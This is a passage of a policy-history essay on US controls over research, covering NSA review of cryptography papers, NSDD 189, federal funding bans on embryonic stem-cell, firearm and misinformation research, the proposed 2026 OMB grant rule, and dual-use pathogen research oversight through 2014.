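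MIT, where Rivest worked, objected that the clause conflicted with its policy and was unnecessary. It already sent its cryptography results to the NSA whenever it sent them to other experts for comment. MIT and the NSF negotiated different wording, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981, more than a year after the NSA intervened. Pierce reports that at least one other scientist turned down an NSF grant because he feared that the NSA would control his funding and research. The NSA made the first award under its own programme in the 1982 fiscal year.

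### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman had meanwhile sought a law to control publication directly. Like the Atomic Energy Act, it would have applied to privately produced information. It would have covered a "central core" of cryptologic information likely to have a discernible adverse effect on national security. The NSA's internal history describes the proposal as "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted to free American trade from Pentagon restrictions and the Carter administration was worried about individual rights.

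The alternative was to ask researchers to cooperate. At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, convened a Public Cryptography Study Group, which first met in March 1980. The NSF paid for the group. Its nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies, university administrators, and the NSA's general counsel. None of the outside members was given a security clearance for the task, so they could not examine the evidence that publication was dangerous, and they agreed to accept the danger as a working assumption.

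The group rejected a compulsory system and recommended trying a voluntary one. The NSA would consult the technical societies about which areas to cover, then invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would promptly return each paper with any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, and explain them as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the director of the NSA and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor publishers would have to take part or accept the advice.

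Davida, a member, wrote the only dissent. He thought it was too hard to separate basic research from knowledge directly useful in real systems, and feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under these procedures and had found national security implications in two. Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how the NSA and the authors resolved both cases, but he does not say what changes the agency asked for. Pierce, however, considers the system a failure and quotes the journalist James Bamford as saying that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it.

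Bamford's judgment looks too strong given the number of submissions. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the study group had not finished its recommendations at the end of 1980, so 46 papers would be roughly a quarter of the field's output or more. Some of them might have reached the NSA anyway, as MIT's did. The count also doesn't show what the other authors were publishing, which was the agency's main concern. Its officials worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough could escape the agency's review, or reach a journal's reviewers before the NSA had read it.

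The review lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it eventually "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied so quickly.

### National Security Decision Directive 189

Wallerstein wrote his history for a National Academy of Sciences review of scientific secrecy in general. The 1982 review concluded that "security through secrecy" would chill research and weaken American technology enough to damage security. It also recommended limiting the use of contract clauses to control scientific information, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

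President Reagan settled the general policy on September 21, 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive applies to federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. Its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research, industrial development and product design.

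Under the directive, the products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and if national security requires control, the government is to use classification. An agency that is uneasy about a funded project therefore has to formally decide that the information is secret, and otherwise should leave the researcher free to publish. This discourages the informal pressure that cryptographers had faced. However, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article from the time, warned of a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum.

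The directive governs the flow of information from research that the government has chosen to fund. It does not require an agency to fund any particular subject, so a list of unfunded research areas is compatible with it.

NSDD 189 was still in force in 2026. Rice (2001), in *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189*, confirmed that the George W. Bush administration would follow it while reviewing export controls. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* calls it "still-current" but under pressure, mainly because of concern about China. Congress has since barred the Defense Department from awarding grants for fundamental research conducted with listed foreign institutions, as Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026) explains. Such a condition restricts who may take part in the research but leaves the results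 unclassified.

### Secure commerce and lost intelligence

Critics of research controls often cite the later success of ideas the NSA had wanted to contain. Diffie and Hellman's work became the basis of modern cryptography, and by 2014 RSA secured most encrypted internet traffic, according to Stanford Magazine. Inman now accepts much of the researchers' case. He told the magazine that if he faced the decision again, he would ask how quickly the researchers could make their systems available to protect companies' information as well as the government's. He pointed to the theft of parts of the F-35 fighter's design as an example of the harm weak civilian security can do.

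The benefits came slowly, though. Inman recalled that for years there was almost no demand for strong encryption outside governments. A short delay in publication might therefore have cost commerce little, but an effective long-term ban would probably have been very costly.

The NSA's fear of losing intelligence is harder to test. In 1980 Inman told the House subcommittee that in documented cases, publication in the United States had led to the loss of vital information. He said the House intelligence committee had seen these cases, but he could not describe them in public. By 2014 he thought the damage had been less dramatic than he had feared, because less foreign traffic was encrypted than the agency had projected. His later view carries some weight, since he was in a position to know and was admitting that his own forecast had been too gloomy. Outsiders still cannot check it, because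 a government that improves its codes after reading an American paper has no reason to say so, and the NSA has good reason to hide which sources it has lost.

It is also unclear how long secrecy would have worked. In 1997 Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, revealed that it had played a part in discovering public-key cryptography before the Stanford group. It had kept the discovery secret, but researchers elsewhere still found the same idea. According to CSL's *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Inman claimed that the NSA had also known of the idea a decade before Diffie and Hellman, but he offered no evidence.

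### Easy to name and hard to contain

Cryptography was unusually well suited to voluntary review. Wallerstein counted only a few dozen researchers in the field, most of whom worked with one another. The NSA understood the science and used it every day, so it could judge a paper's importance, and it found few papers troubling. Wallerstein warned that other fields lacked these advantages.

Even so, the boundaries were disputed. Adleman's research concerned what makes a computation hard or easy, a central question in computer science. That question matters to cryptography because a good cipher has to be easy to use and hard to break. Rivest complained that officials were moving the line between cryptography and other work in a way that affected basic research. Inman had raised the possibility of restricting applications but not theory, and Davida replied that in computer science there was often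 little difference between the two. With a microprocessor, someone could turn an abstract procedure into an encryption machine almost overnight.

This also made the field hard to control. Under the 1976 rules, a biologist cloning primate DNA needed expensive containment, but a cryptographer could pass on a new method in a lecture. Hellman told Inman that even if a law survived in the courts, angry academics might give "100 talks" before submitting a paper for publication. He thought the NSA needed the researchers to want to help.

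The NSA had more success in influencing which ciphers people used. In the 1970s the government was preparing the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that banks and other businesses widely adopted. IBM had designed it with a 64-bit key, the NSA pressed for 48 bits, and they compromised on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so removing eight made it 256 times easier to break a message by trying every key. Hellman and Diffie campaigned publicly for a stronger standard and lost. They remained free to publish better methods, but most equipment makers were reluctant to use a cipher that was not in the standard.

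## Embryos, firearms and misinformation: US bans on funding a subject

The NSA never obtained a list of cryptography research that NSF would refuse to fund. In other fields, Congress, presidents and NSF itself have barred or nearly barred public funding for a subject: research that destroys human embryos, the promotion of gun control, and efforts to combat misinformation. The people behind these restrictions objected to the work on moral grounds or thought it served a political cause; they were not trying to keep dangerous knowledge from an enemy or prevent a laboratory accident. The restrictions are still good evidence about funding conditions, because researchers have measured what happened to the first two fields, and grant notices and court orders give a partial record of the third.

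### The embryo amendment and the 2001 rule

According to *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012), from 1973 the US government refused to fund research on human embryos but left private sponsors free to pay for it. Congress made NIH funding possible in 1993, and the Clinton administration accepted it for some embryo research, but not for experiments that created embryos solely for research.

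A new Republican majority then blocked this funding with the Dickey-Wicker amendment, which took effect in January 1996. Representatives Jay Dickey of Arkansas and Roger Wicker of Mississippi attached it to the annual health budget, and Congress has kept renewing it. It bars federal money for creating human embryos for research and for research in which embryos are "destroyed, discarded, or knowingly subjected to risk of injury or death" greater than the law allows for fetuses in the womb.

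In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, using money from the biotechnology company Geron. These cells can turn into any of the more than 200 cell types in the body. Scientists destroy an embryo to obtain them, but the cells keep dividing, so the resulting "line" can supply many laboratories for years without another embryo. The drafters of the amendment had not foreseen such lines. In 1999 the health department's chief lawyer, Harriet Rabb, concluded that NIH could fund work on lines that someone else derived with private money, because the cells themselves were not embryos. NIH published guidelines in August 2000 and invited proposals.

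George W. Bush became President before NIH had awarded any of this money, and his administration put the proposals on hold. On August 9, 2001, he announced a compromise that allowed federal money to support research on existing stem-cell lines, but not the creation of new lines or any work on them. Private, state and local money remained unrestricted. The policy therefore provided the first federal grants for human embryonic stem-cell research, but most scientists remember it as a ban because they compared it with what they had expected from the Clinton guidelines.

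The cut-off date was a very clear funding condition, but most of the older lines it allowed had been grown on mouse cells, which contaminated them and made them largely unsuitable for treating patients. Researchers who also wanted to use newer lines had to keep that work physically and organisationally separate from anything the government paid for. Fred Gage, who studied how stem cells become brain cells at the Salk Institute in California, told The Scientist in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was "limiting my effort in this field" because it took time and resources from his other work. He could have continued legally by raising private money and equipping a second laboratory.

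### What the rule did to American research

Measuring the effect of the 2001 rule requires estimating how the field would have developed without it. Furman and colleagues started with 16 papers on human embryonic stem cells that NIH had identified as seminal in June 2001. For each year, they counted the later papers that cited any of the 16, separating those with a corresponding author in the United States from the rest. The field was so young that almost any new study would cite at least one of the 16, so the citations show fairly well who was building on the discoveries.

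American laboratories might have lost ground anyway, because other countries were investing more in science. The study therefore used RNA interference, a process by which cells switch off particular genes, as a comparison field. That field also took off in 1998 after an American breakthrough and attracted similar excitement, but no special funding rule applied to it. Few laboratories could easily switch between the two fields.

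The researchers compared the gap between American and foreign output in stem cell research with the same gap in RNA interference. If the number of American papers on RNA interference had grown half as fast as the number of foreign ones after 2001, only a larger lag in stem cells would have counted as a possible effect of the funding rule. The statistical model also allowed for the age of each original paper and how often scientists cited it overall.

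| Period | US stem-cell output relative to the rest of the world, after the comparison with RNA interference |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51 percent lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59 percent lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29 percent lower |
| 2002–2007, average | 41 percent lower |

Relative American output was lowest in 2003, at 40 percent of the foreign level. It then rose, and by 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant.

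The gap in 2001 makes it hard to attribute the whole decline to the rule. Bush announced the rule in August of that year, and the study assumes that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election, together with the freeze on NIH proposals, had already discouraged researchers. Such a chilling effect before any restriction is plausible, but the disputed election was settled only in December 2000, which left little time for a drop in new projects to reduce publications in 2001. Some of that year's gap may have come from the field's rapid growth in countries such as Israel, or from an imperfect match between the two fields.

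The researchers also compared American stem-cell research with unrelated papers from the same journals and found much the same fall and rebound. Compared with research on adult or animal stem cells, it fell behind significantly only in 2002 and 2003. The researchers give this last result less weight because scientists who could not get money for human embryonic cells could easily switch to mouse embryos or adult cells, which would distort the comparison. A funding restriction may therefore lead researchers to move to related work that the funder still accepts.

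Output at the 25 leading research universities fell by about 33 percent on average but had almost fully recovered within a few years. At other American institutions it fell by about 46 percent and recovered only in part. Papers by purely American teams were affected most. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dropped in 2001 and then showed no further effect, probably because the foreign partner could use cells or money that the American could not.

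### State and private money

Private money explains much of the difference between universities. Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding roughly matched federal funding in the years after the rule, although nobody kept complete records. The federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem-cell research in 2005, out of about $550 million for all stem-cell research. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Cornell, Johns Hopkins and Stanford each received pledges of more than $10 million. Few ordinary state universities could raise this much or pay for the duplicate laboratories the rule required.

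State governments were slower to fund the research. Eight states authorised money for it or its facilities, including California, where voters approved $3 billion in bonds in 2004. But no state handed out research grants until New Jersey did in December 2005, and little state money had reached laboratories by 2007. State money therefore cannot have started a recovery that was visible in 2004. Some states restricted the research instead, and Louisiana prohibited the use or destruction of embryos for any purpose.

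The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* goes further, suggesting that the federal limits increased total funding by provoking states, companies and philanthropists to step in. That may be right about the total, but the limits could still have done harm, since the field had lost several years and the new money favoured institutions that were already rich. The disease charities and drug companies that paid for stem-cell research also had a strong interest in cures. A less promising or less popular subject would have attracted fewer alternative funders. AI might attract more, because companies already pay for a great deal of AI research.

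### *Sherley v. Sebelius*

President Obama lifted the 2001 restriction in March 2009. NIH put about $20 million into human embryonic stem-cell research that year and approved the first new lines in December. It accepted only lines from surplus embryos that fertility patients had created for reproduction and agreed to donate. The Dickey-Wicker amendment stayed in force, so NIH still could not pay anyone to derive a line.

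Two scientists who worked with adult stem cells, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, sued the government. They argued that NIH was violating the amendment and forcing them to compete for grants with projects that it had no right to fund. In August 2010 Judge Royce Lamberth ruled that they would probably win and ordered NIH to stop funding such projects. He reasoned that deriving a cell line and experimenting on it were parts of the same research, so every project that used the cells was research in which an embryo had been destroyed, even if someone else had destroyed it years before. That reasoning would also have ruled out funding for work on the lines that Bush had approved.

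An appeals court let the funding resume within weeks, and in April 2011 it overturned the order by two votes to one. The majority thought that "research" could mean either a whole line of work or a single project. It noted that the amendment refers to embryos that "are destroyed", and that the present tense fit NIH's view that only the project seeking money counted. Congress had also renewed the same words year after year, knowing that NIH was funding work on existing stem cell lines. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the ordinary meaning of "research" plainly included deriving the cells. The government eventually won the case, and in January 2013 the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

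By then officials and judges had read the same sentence in at least three ways: no federal money for any of this research, money for lines created before a certain date, and money for any line that met NIH's ethical rules. The three readings shared a definition of an embryo and of destroying one, but differed on where a piece of research begins and ends. That problem arises for any list that names an experiment whose products other people go on using. The repeated changes also caused problems of their own. In *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research*, Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick (2012) asked for more and steadier support.

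### Firearms: a ban on advocacy that stopped research

Jay Dickey also gave his name to a 1996 amendment on firearms. CDC had been funding studies of gun injuries as a public health problem. One of these studies, led by the physician Arthur Kellermann, reported in 1993 that keeping a gun at home was associated with 2.7 times the odds of a homicide there. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main organisation of American gun owners, regarded such work as anti-gun advocacy presented as science, and campaigned to close the CDC centre responsible for it. The NRA had some grounds for suspicion, because Mark Rosenberg, who ran the centre, had said publicly that he wanted to change attitudes to guns as health officials had changed attitudes to cigarettes.

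The Dickey amendment provided that no CDC money for injury prevention "may be used to advocate or promote gun control". It did not mention research. But Congress also cut $2.6 million from the centre's budget, the amount the centre had spent on firearm research the year before, and then restored the money for work on brain injuries. CDC officials could read the amendment as permission to continue careful studies, but the cut gave them reason to fear losing funding if they did.

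CDC largely stopped funding firearm research. In 2013 the campaign group Mayors Against Illegal Guns reported that this funding had fallen 96 percent since the mid-1990s, to about $100,000 a year. CDC also asked the researchers it funded to notify it before they published anything about firearms, and a spokesman confirmed in 2011 that the agency passed these notices to the NRA as a courtesy. The chilling effect extended to the funder, so even researchers willing to study firearms had nowhere in the agency to apply.

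For fiscal year 2012, Congress extended the same wording to the whole health department, including NIH. In January 2013, after the school shooting at Sandy Hook, President Obama told CDC that the amendment did not forbid research and that the research should resume. He asked Congress for $10 million to fund it. Congress refused, and CDC began no major programme.

The best-known estimate of the shortfall in gun violence research comes from David Stark and Nigam Shah, who published it in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2017. They calculated how federal research funding and publications between 2004 and 2015 generally rose with the number of deaths across the 30 leading causes of death in the United States. They then used this pattern to predict the funding and publications for gun violence. It actually received $22 million, or 1.6 percent of the predicted funding, and was the subject of 1,738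 publications, or 4.5 percent of the predicted number.

These figures show severe neglect, but not how much of it the amendment caused, because Stark and Shah compared causes of death, not the years before and after 1996. Falls received even less money in relation to deaths than guns did, although no amendment restricted research on falls. American health funders generally favour diseases over injuries. The collapse of CDC's own spending immediately after 1996 is better evidence of the amendment's effect, although the loss of the $2.6 million also contributed to it.

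Later events suggest that the money mattered more than the amendment's wording. In March 2018 a statement accompanying the federal spending law said that CDC had authority to study the causes of gun violence. The amendment remained, Congress provided no money for the purpose, and little changed. For 2020 Congress set aside $25 million, split equally between CDC and NIH, and both agencies began making grants. Dickey had changed his mind by 2012, when he and Rosenberg, his former opponent, jointly called for more research on preventing gun deaths.

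Other sponsors were much slower to replace federal money for firearm research than for stem-cell research. Firearm research offered no product to sell and had no large group of patients waiting for a cure. California opened a state-funded centre for firearm research in 2017, and a foundation set up by the former energy trader John Arnold pledged $20 million the next year, more than two decades after the amendment.

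### NSF's exclusion of misinformation research

The National Science Foundation once invited the kind of research that it now excludes. In a letter to researchers, it warned that manipulated information undermined public trust and could destabilise democracy and national security. It encouraged proposals through its programme on secure and trustworthy computing.

On April 18, 2025, the National Science Foundation (NSF) published a new statement of priorities, *Updates on priorities* (2025), and began ending grants. NSF will not support research "with the goal of combating" misinformation, disinformation or malinformation (true information that someone spreads to cause harm) if the research could be used to infringe protected speech "in a manner that advances a preferred narrative about significant matters of public debate". The restriction therefore depends on both the researcher's purpose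 and how the work might be used. On a close reading, it leaves room for a study of how rumours spread that makes no attempt to stop them, and perhaps for work on foreign propaganda, but applicants can't be sure NSF will read it that way.

NSF ended hundreds of awards, according to The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025). Many concerned diversity, equity and inclusion, so the total does not show how many awards were ended for studying misinformation. One of the misinformation projects belonged to Marshall Van Alstyne of Boston University. The New York Times' *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025) reports that his team was looking for ways to encourage social media users to verify the sources of their own posts. Such a system could affect what people choose to say, but it is very different from government censorship.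 NSF declined to answer the newspaper's questions.

The procedure gave researchers little chance to argue. NSF would not consider appeals because, it said, it had accused nobody of wrongdoing and so there was nothing to dispute. It returned new proposals that did not fit its priorities "without review", and it used that label even when a panel of experts had already assessed them. It told researchers who asked that there was no list of words to avoid. This was meant to reassure them, but without a list, applicants could check their proposals only against NSF's general description of its priorities.

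The government defends the cuts on free speech grounds. In an executive order of January 20, 2025, quoted in the earth science magazine Eos, President Trump accused the previous administration of violating Americans' speech rights "under the guise of" fighting misinformation. Officials had pressed social media companies to remove posts about subjects such as Covid-19. The Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to this in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it never decided whether the pressure was lawful. Someone who believes it was censorship can reasonably object to funding tools that would make it more efficient. NSF also points out that it has always set its priorities within the policies of Congress and the President, and the researchers remain free to seek money elsewhere.

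Critics reply that the policy itself discriminates against a point of view, since it withholds money according to what researchers hope to achieve. They also object to how little NSF explained its decision. The online publication Indicator reproduced NSF's two-sentence explanation and noted that this was the entire justification for cancelling millions of dollars of committed support. Neither sentence explains how any particular grant infringed anyone's speech. A funder may well be entitled to stop paying for a subject, but ending projects halfway wastes what it has already spent and leaves students and staff without pay.

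The first important court ruling in this dispute came on June 23, 2025, when a federal court in northern California issued a preliminary injunction for University of California researchers whose grants NSF and other agencies had ended by form letter. NSF had to reinstate 114 awards at 45 institutions. The order restored existing grants, whatever their subject, but did not require NSF to accept new proposals on misinformation. In August, in a separate case about NIH, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that an ordinary federal court probably had no power to restore terminated grants. Researchers would have to claim their money in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract disputes, and this made it harder to save a project while it was still running.

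### The proposed grant rule of 2026

The grant rule that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed in May 2026 would let every agency do what NSF had done, on firmer legal ground. It would turn government-wide guidance on grants into a binding regulation, and it partly carries out an August 2025 executive order on grant oversight, according to Akin's *Proposed 2 CFR Part 200 Changes*. The rule would give political appointees the power to refuse to fund a subject, though it names no forbidden subjects itself.

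The appointees would review every discretionary award, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes as perhaps the most significant structural change. They would still receive reviewers' scores but could not simply defer to them. An agency could also end an existing award that did not serve its priorities or the national interest "as they exist at the time of the termination", so a project that matched the government's priorities when it won its grant could lose the money after an election. The agency would have to give only a brief summary of its reasons, and the recipient could not appeal.

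The official notice, which the Education Department's Federal Student Aid office republished as *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), gives the aims as transparency, accountability and the prevention of waste. Hal Duncan, the nominee for deputy director of OMB, defended the plan before a Senate committee in June, according to Scholtes's *OMB nominee touts plan to give Trump appointees power to kill grants* (2026). Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said in November that the changes would align grants with the administration's priorities and make clear who has the final say, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026). The democratic argument for the plan is that voters can hold a President responsible for how agencies spend public money but have no say over a panel of professors who review one another's work.

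Opponents think the new powers would make decisions less accountable. Vergano (2026), in *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*, reported that the change would make the review of research grants opaque. *FAS Comment RE*, the formal response to OMB from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, makes the most detailed case. It accepts that peer review has become slow and averse to risk, but argues that peer review leaves a record of the criteria and the reasons for a decision, which an applicant can challenge, while the political review would have no deadline, no predictable standards and no appeal. If OMB insists on the political review, the group wants specific criteria published before the application deadline, the review finished within 30 days and every refusal explained in writing.

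These safeguards would move the system back towards a published list. An administration could still exclude misinformation research, for example, but it would have to announce the exclusion before anyone spent months on a proposal. The Federation of American Scientists expects that, without them, the risk of sudden termination would discourage some researchers and institutions from applying, though nobody has yet measured such an effect. For its related objection to the rule's limits on foreign collaboration, the group cites the precedent of the Wolf Amendment, which since 2011 has barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval. The burden of seeking an exception has discouraged collaborations that would have been useful.

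The proposal drew almost half a million comments according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026), and at least 164,000 according to Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026). Before OMB could finish the rule, Congress blocked it, and any substantially similar rule, through December 11 in Section 157 of the stopgap spending law of September 2. Members of both parties objected to the proposal. The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026), though many members were also voting to keep the government open.

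The administration looked for other routes. In September, reports described a planned executive order that would have let political appointees, including the director of OMB, block NIH grants. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, objected that this would defeat the purpose of the law Congress had just passed, and the White House backed away within days, according to Akin. Agencies also began to write parts of the rule into their own policies. In November, more than 100 organisations complained to Congress that the Education Department and NSF had proposed matching rules and that NASA and three other departments were adopting some of the provisions, Inside Higher Ed reported. NSF has since removed the provisions that rested solely on OMB's proposal from its draft, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal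 from AIBS, an association of biologists that opposes the rule.

OMB is still pursuing the rule. Legal 500's *Tribes* (2026) reports that the agency scheduled consultations with Native American tribes for November 9 and 10 and said it would consider their views before taking final action. Democrats won control of the next Congress that month, and Rosa DeLauro, who is in line to lead the House Appropriations Committee, insists that any final spending agreement block the rule, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

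But the new Congress does not meet until January. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that, at the end of November, the parties had not agreed on how to fund the government after December 11. The White House has suggested another stopgap until March 31. Unless Congress repeats the prohibition in that stopgap or passes it separately, OMB can issue the rule from December 12.

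## Pathogen research: lists of agents and experiments, 2004 to 2024

Officials mostly wanted pathogen research to continue, but they feared that some of it could start an epidemic through an accident or deliberate misuse. They therefore relied mainly on watch lists, whereas Congress and successive administrations cut off money for embryo, firearm and misinformation research because they objected to the work or its politics. Officials revised the watch lists several times over twenty years. They began with types of experiment, moved to a few named pathogens combined with feared effects, and then added a category for any pathogen that might cause a pandemic.

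### The seven experiments of concern

The idea began with the Fink report of 2004, the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. Its committee, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, worked after the 2001 anthrax letters, when Congress was spending billions of dollars on defence against biological weapons. NIH alone received $1.5 billion for such research in the 2003 budget. The committee expected this money to produce many more experiments whose results someone could misuse.

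US law already controlled who could possess the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, and the recombinant DNA guidelines dealt with accidents. But nobody had the job of deciding, before an experiment began, whether its potential for misuse outweighed its benefits. The committee proposed that experts review seven classes of experiment before anyone carried them out or published them in full. These were experiments that would:

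1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective
2. make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
3. make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
4. make a pathogen more transmissible
5. change the range of species that a pathogen infects
6. help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
7. enable someone to turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

The list named no particular pathogens, so it covered work on any microbe. The committee did not propose banning any class of experiment outright. It thought that even the experiments most open to misuse might help doctors detect or treat a disease, and that only scientists looking at individual cases could weigh the risk of misuse against the medical benefit. The National Academies explained that the committee preferred better communication between scientists and government to methods that would "identify and prohibit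 certain areas of research".

The review would have used the oversight system dating from 1976. Researchers would state on their usual biosafety form whether a project fell into one of the seven classes. The local biosafety committee would clear most projects and send the hard ones to an enlarged Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). The Fink committee wanted this review to cover companies as well as universities, regardless of who was paying. That was ambitious, because most of the roughly 400 local committees existed only because NIH funding required them.

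The committee knew that its list was incomplete. It had dealt only with microbes and their products, and expected later drafters to add other threats. It also worried about vagueness, and opposed creating a category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology because it thought the chilling effect on biodefence research would do more harm than accidentally publishing a dangerous result.

The government soon set up the advisory board the committee had requested, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The board proposed a definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC), but officials did not make the review compulsory, so for eight years the list of seven experiments was advice that funders and researchers could ignore.

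### The H5N1 papers

The two H5N1 bird flu studies published in 2012 showed the gap this left. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, supported both, as its director told the Senate in *Dual Use Research of Concern* (Fauci 2012). The work plainly belonged in the Fink report's fourth class, since the researchers aimed to learn how the virus could become more transmissible. But the NSABB considered the risk of misuse only in the autumn of 2011, when the experiments were over and the manuscripts were with *Science* and *Nature*.

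In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The next month the leading researchers in the field announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which lasted a year. At the end of March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its advice, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The health secretary agreed on April 20, according to the NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*, and both papers were in print by the end of June.

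Few people were happy with this process. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained in a letter to NIH that officials had arranged the March meeting to favour publication. The letter is in the record of a U.S. Senate hearing, *Biological Security* (2012). The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*, a step that American law did not require of Kawaoka.

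The dispute also bore out the Fink report's warning that scientists have usually shared much of their work informally before they submit a paper. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta. Officials therefore had a real choice about such research only when they awarded the grant. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) described several further measures, such as confining the experiments to the most secure laboratories, but cautioned that all of them might reduce the number and quality of studies.

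### Fifteen agents and seven effects

On March 29, 2012, as the NSABB met to reconsider the papers, the White House released the four-page *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern*. It required federal agencies to search the research they funded or conducted for projects that both involved at least one of 15 listed agents and toxins and produced, or were reasonably expected to produce, at least one of seven listed effects.

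The 15 agents and toxins included the viruses that cause smallpox, Ebola and foot-and-mouth disease, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, and botulinum toxin. The list also included highly pathogenic bird flu virus and the reconstructed 1918 pandemic influenza virus. The seven effects came largely from the Fink report, with some rearrangement.

| Fink report, 2004 | DURC policy, 2012 |
|---|---|
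| Make a vaccine ineffective | Disrupt immunity or a vaccine "without clinical or agricultural justification" |
| Resist drugs | Resist drugs or other treatments, or evade detection |
| Evade detection | Combined with drug resistance |
| Increase virulence, or make a harmless microbe virulent | Increase the harm that a listed agent does |
| Increase transmissibility | Increase stability, transmissibility or the ability to spread the agent |
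| Change the host range | Change the host range or the tissues infected |
| Enable weaponization | No separate item |
| No separate item | Make a host population more susceptible |
| No separate item | Recreate a listed agent that is extinct or eradicated |

A project that met both parts of the test counted as DURC only if the agency decided that someone could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat with broad consequences. The two lists limited this expert review to a manageable number of projects. All 15 agents were already select agents, so the laboratories that held them were registered with the government, and an official could do the first part of the screening by checking the agent's name.

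If a project was DURC, the agency and the researcher agreed on a plan to reduce the risk, for example by redesigning the experiment, tightening security or deciding in advance how to publish. If no plan was good enough, the agency could classify the work, refuse or end the funding, or ask the researcher to leave details out of a paper. If it could not change the terms of an existing grant, it could only ask the institution to take precautions voluntarily.

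Adding a list of agents made the test much easier to apply, but it excluded much of the research the Fink committee had wanted to cover. The policy did not cover an experiment that made a harmless microbe dangerous, because the microbe was not on the list. It also did not cover any work on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases.

A companion policy followed on September 24, 2014. The White House's *Strengthening Safety and Security across the U.S. Life Sciences Research Enterprise* presented it as building on the 2012 policy. It kept the same 15 agents and seven effects, but researchers now had to identify which of their own projects it covered. A review panel at each institution then had to assess the risk and draft the plan for the funding agency to approve. Universities had to comply from September 24, 2015, according to the University of North Texas'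 *Regulatory Background*.

It is hard to say how many projects these policies covered, because the counts were not routinely made public. The 2012 policy gave agencies 60 days to count the projects that used a listed agent and, among those, the ones that could also produce a listed effect. They had 90 days to count the projects that were dual use research of concern (DURC). Agencies reported the totals to the President's homeland security adviser, and then reported again twice a year.

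The best published figures are in *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. NIH officials told GAO that NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the 15 agents between December 2017 and June 2024. The yearly figures overlap because most projects run for several years. They also cover only the first part of the test, whether a project involves a listed agent. Fewer projects must have been capable of producing a listed effect, and officials must have judged fewer still to be DURC. Two other parts of the health department, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the preparedness agency ASPR, had funded no DURC by December 2024.

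A few hundred projects is a small share of the tens of thousands the agency supports. But without the final totals, nobody outside government can tell whether the seven effects usefully separated dangerous projects from harmless ones.

### The funding pause of October 2014

In June 2014 CDC staff sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they thought they had killed. In July FDA researchers found vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room. Neither incident involved gain-of-function research, but both made it harder to trust even the best laboratories with an enhanced influenza virus.

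On October 17, 2014, the White House stopped new federal funding for research that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It asked researchers already funded for such work to stop voluntarily. Studies of natural strains could continue unless they were likely to have the same effects. This was the only general list of unfunded research in the period, and it went beyond the DURC policy by covering the two coronaviruses and every kind of influenza.

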